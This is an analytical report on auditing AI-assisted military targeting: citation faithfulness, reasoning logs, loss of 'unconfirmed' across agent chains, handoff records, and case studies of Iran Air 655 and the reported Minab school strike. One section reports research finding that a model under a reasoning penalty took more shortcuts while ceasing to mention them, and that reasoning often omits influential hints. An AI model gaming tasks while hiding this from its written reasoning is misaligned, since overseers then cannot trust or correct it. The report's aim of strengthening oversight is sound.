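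The experiment used a small open model, and larger ones may do better. Three versions of the model that had been trained to search by rewarding correct answers cited no more faithfully than the original. The rates do not exactly measure the share of unfaithful citations, because a citation that stays put may still have had nothing to do with the answer. They do show that matching words can attract a citation. This is a particular risk when a headquarters stores machine-written summaries alongside raw reports. A model may later find "the warehouse at Orlo stores rockets" in an earlier summary, where the wording matches exactly, and cite the summary instead of the cable.

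### Written reasoning as a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the warehouse, this text might compare several sites, mention the drivers and settle on Orlo. An investigator would turn to it first because it looks like the readable chain of steps that the calculation lacks.

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint in a question. When the hint changes the answer, they know it influenced the model and can check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The rate was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. Such hints are common in a headquarters, for example when a commander asks, "Isn't it the warehouse?" If the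 same rate held there, the log would omit the commander's influence in nearly half the cases where it changed the answer.

The answer shown to the user may contain even less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword count in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Counting keywords is crude, since a text can mention a hint only to dismiss it, but the gap is large enough to justify saving the reasoning with the answer where the supplier makes it available.

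Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good grade on a task without doing it properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model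 kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The run was small and not part of any production model, but an armed force could easily repeat the mistake. Reviewers might find "target unconfirmed, proposing it anyway" in the reasoning logs and ask the supplier to train the model until such lines disappear. The model may well stop writing them but keep proposing unconfirmed targets. It would be safer to penalise the bad recommendation without penalising the reasoning text.

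Newer models may do more of their reasoning outside the text they write. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat its internal calculations before it writes the next word. This could make written reasoning a poorer guide to what the model did, although, according to the report, it has not been a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra.

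The reasoning can still be useful. If the text for Orlo says "the report is unconfirmed, but the warehouse is the only target in range", the investigator has a strong lead and can test it by rerunning the model with more targets in range. But if the text doesn't mention the commander's opinion, the investigator has learned very little about whether that opinion mattered.

### How "unconfirmed" disappears

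So far, the model has read the cable itself. In a larger system, several agents may handle the cable's contents before a recommendation reaches the officer:

| Agent | Text it passes on |
|---|---|
| Translation | Two lorry drivers report that rockets may have arrived at the Orlo grain warehouse on Sunday. Unconfirmed. |
| Daily summary | Drivers report possible rocket delivery to Orlo grain warehouse. |
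| Target list | Orlo grain warehouse. Function: rocket storage. |
| Planning | Priority 2: strike Orlo warehouse to cut rocket supply. |
| Briefing | Strike the grain warehouse at Orlo, which stores rockets. |

The summary agent drops "unconfirmed" but keeps "possible", which is defensible in a short text. The serious loss occurs in the target list, which has a field for the building's function but none for doubt about it. The planning and briefing agents then accurately reflect what they received. A provenance graph would link all five texts correctly, and an officer who followed the links back to the cable would find the warning, but nothing in the final sentence gives the officer a reason to look. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem at the last step of a chain, where even a program meant to check the answer receives polished text that omits the doubts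 behind it.

Experiments suggest that Orlo would not be unusual. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed a 195-word news article along chains of 100 model calls, each told to share the important parts. The place name survived in every chain, but about half of the hedged wording was gone after a single retelling. The article contained only two hedges, so the exact rate means little. In a second experiment, ten texts on artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and the chains moved all of them towards the same moderate confidence. For a commander, this may be worse than a general drift towards certainty, because a rumour and a confirmed sighting would sound alike. Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

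Medicine is a closer parallel, since doctors also hand over cases with open questions. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise clinical notes for the next clinician. Of the findings they included, the summaries kept the original degree of certainty in only 43% to 46% of cases and turned about two in five into definite statements, for example by shortening "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". An explicit instruction to preserve uncertainty raised the best result to 62.5%. If that rate held at Orlo and each step were independent, three successive summaries would preserve the original degree of certainty about a quarter of the time (0.625³ ≈ 0.24).

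When Du and colleagues asked one of the models directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level out of five in 78% of cases. The failure therefore arose when the models were writing, not simply from misunderstanding the hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty, which may explain the failure.

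One remedy is for each agent to work from the original records instead of the previous agent's summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with small games whose rules the agents had to discover. It compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each and left a 300-character note for the next. The chain did about as well as the single agent had after four games. When the writers could consult the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. Telling them to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference. The percentages may not transfer to Orlo, where the agents only had to pass a word along, not work out rules. The method should still help if the briefing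 agent is allowed to read the informant's cable, which it may not be in an intelligence service.

A headquarters could also record doubt in a separate status field instead of relying on the prose to convey it. Ordinary software would copy a status such as "unconfirmed, one report" from the cable to every later item, and only a named person or a new report could change it. Each statement would need its own status, because the warehouse's location may be certain while its contents are not. Asking the model for a confidence figure is a poor substitute, because in a 2023 experiment described in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. The briefing agent could still write "stores rockets" beside a field that reads "unconfirmed". A separate program would have to compare the two before the officer sees them, and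 if it judged certainty no better than the model in the medical study, it would miss some of the conflicts.

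## Recording decisions and handoffs between people and machines

Perhaps a dozen people will handle the recommendation to strike the grain warehouse at Orlo before an aircraft takes off, and most of them will rely on something a colleague or a program did earlier. The workflow record should show what each of them did.

### From proposal to strike

The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists five steps in building a target list: nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. Vetting checks the intelligence about a target. Validation checks that a strike would serve the commander's aims and that the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) allow it. Approval, the strike and a damage assessment follow. US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine (2018) treats targeting as a cycle because the results of one strike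 affect the choice of the next.

For the warehouse, the main handoffs might look like this:

| Step | Who hands what to whom | What the record most needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The intelligence officer passes the warehouse and the reasons for striking it to the targeting staff | That a model proposed it, and which of its answers the officer used |
| Intelligence check | Analysts who did not propose the target return it with their own assessment | Which reports they opened, and whether anything besides the two drivers' story points to rockets |
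| Legal review | A lawyer passes advice to the commander | Which estimate of civilian harm the lawyer used, and any conditions |
| Approval | The commander passes an order to the operations staff | The commander's authority for this type of target, the limits on weapon and time, and when the approval expires |
| Strike | The operations staff pass the target to an aircrew, who report back | The last check before release, and anything that had changed by then |
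| Assessment | Analysts pass the results to everyone who handled the target | Whether there were rockets, and whom the strike harmed |

Staff under pressure may skip the last row, but officers need that feedback to judge how much to trust the model. If the warehouse burns without further explosions, it may have held only grain, and the officer should know that before the model's next suggestion arrives.

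A single entry in the workflow record needs seven parts. The lawyer's might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Major Lind |
| Authority | Legal adviser; may advise but not approve |
| Time | Opened the file at 14:02, decided at 14:20 |
| Version seen | Target file 3, civilian-harm estimate 2 |
| Decision | No legal objection to a strike after dark |
| Reason | Rockets would make the warehouse a lawful target, and the workers leave at 18:00 |
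| Dissent or open question | Only two drivers report the rockets; check again before launch |

Software can fill in the first four parts by itself. Only Lind can supply the last three, which are the most useful to the next person. The operations staff can see from the reason that they must call Lind again if the workers start a night shift. The open question keeps the commander from mistaking the lawyer's approval for confirmation that the rockets exist.

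The entry should also make clear which question the reviewer answered. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting the legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. Burning the warehouse could be lawful and still leave a town without its winter food. If the log contains only "reviewed, no objection", a commander may assume the lawyer's answer covers both questions.

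### How a handoff fails

People can lose a caveat in a handoff as easily as language models can. Lind's advice applies only to a strike after dark. If the form for the next step has a yes/no box for legal approval but no space for conditions, the operations staff may schedule the strike for 15:00, when the warehouse is full of workers.

Identifiers can change too. Suppose two databases list the warehouse, one as target 118 and the other as 304. Software merges the entries, keeps 304 and later assigns 118 to a fuel depot. Lind, who still has 118 in her notes, phones to ask whether anyone lives near target 118 and gets a correct answer about the depot. Neither person on the call would have reason to notice that they mean different targets. The system could prevent this by never reusing a number and by redirecting anyone who enters an old number to the current one.

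Often each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked. Lind assumes the analysts confirmed the rockets, the analysts assume the proposing officer read the cable, and the commander sees three approvals. Suppose each reviewer would catch the false "stores rockets" 70% of the time by reading the cable. If all three read it and their mistakes are unrelated, the error gets past them in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. If only the first reads it and the others rely on that, the error gets through in 30% of cases, but the log shows the same three approvals.

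An approval can also stay in place after the plan changes. At 15:10 a planning program finds that the aircraft with the small bomb is unavailable, so it substitutes one with a bomb four times as heavy. The screen still shows Lind's approval, although she reviewed only the harm that the small bomb would do. Tying each approval to one version of the plan, and cancelling it when that version changes, would prevent this. But if correcting a spelling mistake also cancels approvals, reviewers will soon learn to click again without reading. The staff have to decide in advance which changes cancel an approval, such as changes to the weapon, the place, the time of attack or the number of people nearby.

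### What a click proves

If the log shows that Lind pressed "approve" at 14:20:07, and nobody has altered it since, then someone using her account approved the target. The log doesn't show whether she read the estimate.

Timings can show that a reviewer did not read a file, but not that she did. She cannot have read a forty-page file that she opened six seconds before approving it, but if she had it open for eighteen minutes, she may have read it or taken a phone call. A count of rejections is also ambiguous. A reviewer who approves all 400 proposed targets may have received only good proposals, or may have stopped looking after the tenth.

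To get better evidence that a reviewer checked, the staff could require something that is hard to do without checking. For example, the form could ask how many people the estimate expects inside the warehouse at the time of the strike, though this works less well once reviewers have an AI assistant that can fill in the answer. The staff could also mix in test targets with known faults, such as a "confirmed" claim based on an unconfirmed cable, and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures how well a group of reviewers usually checks, but it can't establish that Lind checked Orlo.

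### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the radar tracks and the operators' button presses. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these records minute by minute with what the crew remembered.

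The crew's first error was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft transmit a code in reply to a ship's electronic query. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the equipment that received the codes did not automatically follow it and stayed set on the airfield, where it probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. According to the investigation's timeline, the operator reported a "possible F-14", an American-built fighter that Iran flew. Within about a minute, a colleague had labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, and the ship's senior air-defence officer had told headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. A reviewing general quoted the operator as saying "breaks as F-14", so the operator may not have said "possible". Another officer then jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will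 Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it, but no one else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

Meanwhile, the aircraft's track number had changed. *Vincennes* first labelled it 4474, and a nearby frigate, *Sides*, reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. A few minutes later, a British ship transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away.

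Rogers believed that this misled him. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis based partly on interviews with him, gives his account. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator typed in the four digits. The console showed a US Navy jet descending at 459 knots. Aegis gave no alert when it changed an aircraft's number, so neither of them knew that they had the wrong aircraft. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the Navy, gives much the same account.

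Rogers's argument concerns track number 4474, so the official investigation did not answer it by concluding that no mix-up had occurred because 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. The recordings partly support him. At 06:52 Greenwich time, about two minutes before the ship fired, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The airliner's recorded speed peaked at 385 knots, yet the ship's report afterwards gave 445. Dotterway adds that leaving out the 4474 reading strengthens the correlation between altitude and range from −0.293 to −0.997, but this shows only the undisputed fact that the reading came from another aircraft.

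The timing is harder to reconcile with Rogers's account. Aegis dropped the second track numbered 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it. The investigators put the first report of a descent just after 06:53:45, and by then nobody could have called up that track. Some of the crew remembered a descent about a minute earlier, so they may have first got the idea from the reused number. The reused number probably doesn't explain the repeated reports in the last half-minute.

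The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose console would have shown a steady climb. The investigators suspected that stress had led him to see what he expected of an attacking fighter. They also considered a simpler explanation, that he called out distances and the others took them for altitudes. A countdown of "eleven, ten, nine" miles would sound like a fall from 11,000 feet to 9,000. Three others supported his reports, though it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. The senior air-defence officer could have read the altitude on his own console but passed the reports on to Rogers without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the crew members who made the reports. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude.

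According to Cox, the captain of *Sides* correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and not sending out signals typical of an F-14. But he assumed the far more advanced cruiser had better information, and kept his assessment to himself.

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The recordings show that the airliner was then above 12,000 feet and climbing, inside its assigned air corridor and sending only a civilian code. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Several of Rogers's crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed as it fell after being hit. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs repeated the crew's mistake in the first public account, describing a diving plane outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Investigators used the recordings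 to correct this account within seven weeks.

The tapes were less helpful in establishing what people had checked. They show one operator pressing a button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, because another officer had not finished the authorisation. They also show which operators had selected the airliner, and therefore had its altitude in front of them, but not which of them read it.

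The Department of Defense report notes that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. The correct altitude was in the system throughout, but the record helped only the investigators. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended looking into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the situation just before firing. These seem better remedies than a longer log because they would give the captain the fact he needed in time to use it.

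### The I-PASS study

The best evidence that structured handoffs reduce errors comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested a method called I-PASS at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points so the first doctor can correct any mistakes.

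Each hospital measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible mistakes. Two doctors then classified each possible mistake without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
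| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The third row serves as a check, because better handoffs should not affect harm that no one could have prevented, and that harm barely changed. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS, and the nurses knew which period they were searching. One hospital also had an unusually large drop, from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8, and without it the overall fall would be about 17%. Medication errors, the largest category, did not change significantly.

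Starmer and colleagues found that handoff documents became more complete across the programme and that written and oral handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0, though this could be chance. A headquarters that judges its handoffs by whether staff fill in every box could therefore overestimate how well they prevent errors.

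Later studies show a similar gap. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine handoff elements had improved, but there was no significant difference in readmissions or in several complications. These outcomes have many causes besides bad handoffs, so the study may have been unable to detect a benefit. It is also difficult to keep staff following the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke et al. in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

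### From the ward to the headquarters

A headquarters works in shifts, and the night team needs to know what is urgent, what remains in doubt and what to do if the situation changes. I-PASS, a protocol for hospital handoffs, should work fairly well here too. Reading a message back is already familiar to anyone who has used a military radio.

Passing a target from an analyst to a lawyer differs from a hospital handoff because the lawyer does not take over the analyst's job and may not know which doubts matter. Enemies may also plant false reports, which hospitals don't face. In the study, nurses reviewed patients' records five days a week, so the hospitals learned about their mistakes, but a military staff may never find out what was in the warehouse.

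A large headquarters could find the staff time for spoken handoffs. A spoken I-PASS handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient. If each target required five such conversations, and there was one target every four minutes as in the Iran campaign, about three conversations would be going on at any moment (5 × 2.5 ÷ 4). Staffing them would be much harder for a small cell that uses software because it has few people.

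Nobody in the study received a handoff from a machine, but the receiver's summary could still be useful in that case. The officer might type "one unconfirmed report of rockets", and software could compare this with the cable's status before passing the target on. When a person hands off to a model, the model's summary is weaker evidence than a colleague's, because a model can repeat an instruction fluently and still fail to follow it at the next step. The operations staff would need to check the model's plan against Lind's condition.

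### Extra work and defensive records

Starmer and colleagues observed hospital doctors for 8,128 hours and found no significant change in the length of spoken handoffs, time at the computer or time with patients after I-PASS was introduced. This is evidence against the most common objection to recording, that it takes time away from the job. However, these doctors were already handing over patients before the study, and I-PASS mostly reorganised what they said and wrote. They also attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour practice session. A headquarters that now passes targets on with a click would have to add a conversation, which would take time. Recording identity, time and version automatically would reduce typing, and staff could reserve written reasons for decisions that are hard to reverse.

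Critics also worry that people who expect their records to be inspected will write them to protect themselves from blame. Lind might attach the same ten caveats to every target, so that she can point to one of them whatever goes wrong. An analyst with doubts might mention them by phone and leave them out of the log. The hospital study provides little evidence on this, because its handoff notes were written for the next doctor, and Starmer and colleagues did not measure defensive behaviour.

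One reply is that a detailed record can also protect people. The best evidence for Rogers's account is a five-second entry that he did not make and could not have invented. Another is to keep the note for the next shift separate from any disciplinary file, so that an admission of doubt does not count against its author. An armed force can't separate them completely, because it can't promise to ignore the notes if it suspects an unlawful strike. It can at least check whether staff ever record dissent. If a staff handles hundreds of targets in a month and the dissent box is always empty, its members are probably voicing their doubts elsewhere or have stopped having them.

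## How a correction failed to reach the target database before the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. An American analyst reportedly noticed in 2019 that it had become a school, but the US military's target data still described it as a military site.

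Public satellite images show how the site changed, but nearly everything known about the American side comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, often about an investigation that the Pentagon has not published. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting, the United States has not formally acknowledged responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, which it said had used two cruise missiles.

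The death toll also differs by source. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more in March. By July, Iranian state media were reporting that 168 children and 14 adults had died, a total of 182. That month, a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. One source may have confused the number of children killed with the minimum number of total deaths, since both are given as 168.

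### From naval base to school

In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that a wall was in place by 2015 and the new entrances by early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened there.

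The analyst's note dates from 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the *authoritative database*, the official store of target data that other systems must use. At least two intelligence databases reportedly never had such a link. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a similar account from CNN's sources, in which a surveillance tool picked up the changes but the findings never reached the database. Both accounts probably describe the same episode. The public doesn't know which agency the analyst worked for, or whether the analyst told anyone else or had permission to edit the official entry.

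### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds intelligence on other countries' forces and infrastructure. Each potential target has a number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff. If neither office was sure which of them was responsible, each may have left the work to the other.

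In *Defense Intelligence* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the plan to replace MIDB. It found that MIDB was more than 20 years old, lacked room for all the information that forces needed, and relied heavily on manual updates. The DIA planned no major upgrades before the replacement. Hundreds of other military systems drew on the database, so a wrong label could spread to many of them. Only certain organisations could change records in each subject area, which limited who could enter a correction. MIDB also held no publicly available information, so it could not include the school's own web pages.

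The replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. The DIA began work on it in 2018 and intended it to take in far more data, automate much of the updating and let anyone in defence intelligence add or change a record. An analyst who spotted a school could then correct the entry directly, but an analyst who mistook a barracks for a school could also introduce an error. GAO noted that the DIA had not made clear how it would check all these changes in good time. Modernising other systems to make full use of MARS would also cost money, with one early estimate of $155 million for three targeting systems alone.

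GAO's only recommendation was that the DIA draw up a proper plan for consulting the organisations that would use MARS. The DIA issued the plan in June 2021, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. That was a reasonable result for an audit of a software project, but GAO had not set out to check whether individual target entries were correct, so closing the recommendation gave no assurance that they were.

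In October 2024, Defense One reported that the DIA expected MARS to be fully operational in 2026, about a year later than planned. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave the date as early 2026 and said MIDB would shut down afterwards. The war therefore began around the time MARS was due to replace MIDB. The Decoder describes MIDB as still central and the transition as years behind schedule. It is not publicly known which system supplied the school's entry, though most accounts point to MIDB.

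Old target data had also led to a deadly error in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance "has suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin". A similar staff shortage may have contributed to the Minab strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a neglected career and said that he could barely find people for it even in 2017. Barnes and colleagues add that Iran's navy had not been among the DIA's main priorities.

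### Reviews, warnings and approval

The Los Angeles Times reported that officials reviewed the building several times after 2019 and never updated its entry. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defense secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine, 2026), but his letter relies on press reports and does not independently confirm them. It is unknown what the reviewers looked at. One may have studied a new image, while another may only have confirmed that the coordinates matched the entry.

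The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. An image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrances and the sports field, so the age of the imagery does not seem to explain the error, though people often blame it. If the reported age is right, the reviewers had a picture of a school and did not recognise it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a plausible reason. Its sources say the changes were subtle, and that reviewers who did not compare the image with an older one would have had little reason to doubt the label.

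CNN's sources say that the platform staff used to develop targets also displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed these alerts. Two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

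Several other checks could have caught the mistake:

- Intelligence officers are expected to compare older DIA data with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Barnes and colleagues report from unnamed sources that CENTCOM officers used the outdated data to create the coordinates. Why nobody verified it is unknown.
- Reviewers would normally look over a planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If something looked odd, they could ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel. Whether anyone asked is unknown.
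- Target vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets, but whether it carried out formal vetting is unknown.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions that affected the team's role.

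A three-star commander usually approves a strike, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. The name of the person who approved this one is not public. The label that person saw is also uncertain. One source told the Washington Post that the entry listed the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether the missile had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

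### Which records would have exposed the error

The table takes each link in turn. "In time" means before the missile launch.

| What went wrong | Basis | Would a record have exposed it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The entry kept its old label after the site changed | Public images and unnamed sources | Provenance record, if it gave the date of the observation behind the label |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | Unnamed sources | Workflow record, if the objection stayed open across systems until someone answered it |
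| Later reviews left the entry unchanged | Unnamed sources | Workflow record, if it listed what each reviewer had examined |
| Reviewers did not recognise a school in the imagery | Inferred from the reported age of the imagery | Neither |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Unnamed sources | Neither, because they had already seen the warnings |
| Formal vetting may not have taken place | Unknown | Workflow record, if a missing step blocked approval |
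| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Unnamed sources | Workflow record, on the same condition |
| Someone approved the strike | Name unknown | Neither, though a name would help an investigator |

A provenance record would probably have missed the 2019 note. The note contradicted the target entry and was not one of its sources, so a backward query from the entry would not have reached it. Even if every link in the record had been correct, the officer would have found only old reports of a naval facility. To find the note, the software would have had to search by the target's number or coordinates for everything written about the building.

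A workflow record suits this problem better because it treats the note as an unfinished task. The analyst's objection would get a number, go to whichever agency maintained the entry, and stay open until a named person accepted or rejected it. By the day of the strike, it would have been open for more than six years. Kaine has asked the Pentagon what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards.

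The bypassed warnings are harder for the proposal to deal with. One of the main purposes of a provenance record is to show commanders when the intelligence behind a target is old. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings gave commanders this information in time and they went ahead. The warnings may not have helped them much to pick out the school. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and if the data on Iran was similar, the same warning may have appeared beside hundreds of entries, most of them still correct. That explains why a commander in a hurry might dismiss the warnings, but it doesn't excuse doing so, since commanders could have held back the old targets until someone had checked them.

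The school was also easy to find without any of these records. Just Security notes that the school had had a web presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A short web search would have been more useful than a record of what the military knew about the building.

### The part played by AI

Within days of the strike, critics blamed AI and officials disputed this. The officials who briefed Barnes and colleagues in March had considered whether AI models or other software were at fault, but thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to a common human error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argues that software able to read more material might have prevented the strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed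 at least 42 people and one on misidentified individuals in 2021 that killed 10.

In September, Bloomberg reported that, according to people involved in the internal review, the school was among the sites that the Maven Smart System recommended attacking on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. EconoTimes stresses that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack.

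These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label was almost certainly a human failure, and it was years old before Maven could have passed it on. Maven may then have used the old entry to produce a new recommendation with a rank and precise coordinates. An officer could easily take that to mean that a person or a system had looked at the site recently.

It is less clear whether Maven put the school on the list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but calls AI's role unclear. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested and prioritised targets for the campaign. However, a former senior defense official told the paper it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list from decades of planning. Hundreds of locations were added in the final weeks, and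 nobody has said publicly whether the school was one of them.

Bloomberg's account of overconfidence and CNN's account of expediency could both be true of different people in the same headquarters. Officers who don't look further because they believe Maven's recommendation are trusting it too much, and better training or a clearer display might help. Commanders who see that the data is old and proceed to save time are making a deliberate choice, perhaps with no illusions about the software, so they would need a rule that they cannot waive alone. Bloomberg's sources were involved in the review and spoke six months later than Albergotti's, so they probably knew more. But they were also anonymous, and nobody outside can yet compare their account with the interviews.

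Even a full account might not settle whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The Belgrade bombing shows that an old error can go undetected even when no such software is used. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that pace left far less attention for each target than a slower campaign would have. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A system that works as programmed can still make a mistake more likely if it produces targets faster than people can check them.

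### The unpublished inquiry

The United States opened a formal investigation in March. According to Michigan Public (2026), investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon says it assigned the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that CENTCOM has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and required further investigation.

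The military seems to have known the basic facts much earlier. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike and suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an embarrassing result. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disputed this.

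The delay also affected people who were still choosing targets. CENTCOM reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, even though commanders still launching strikes might have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

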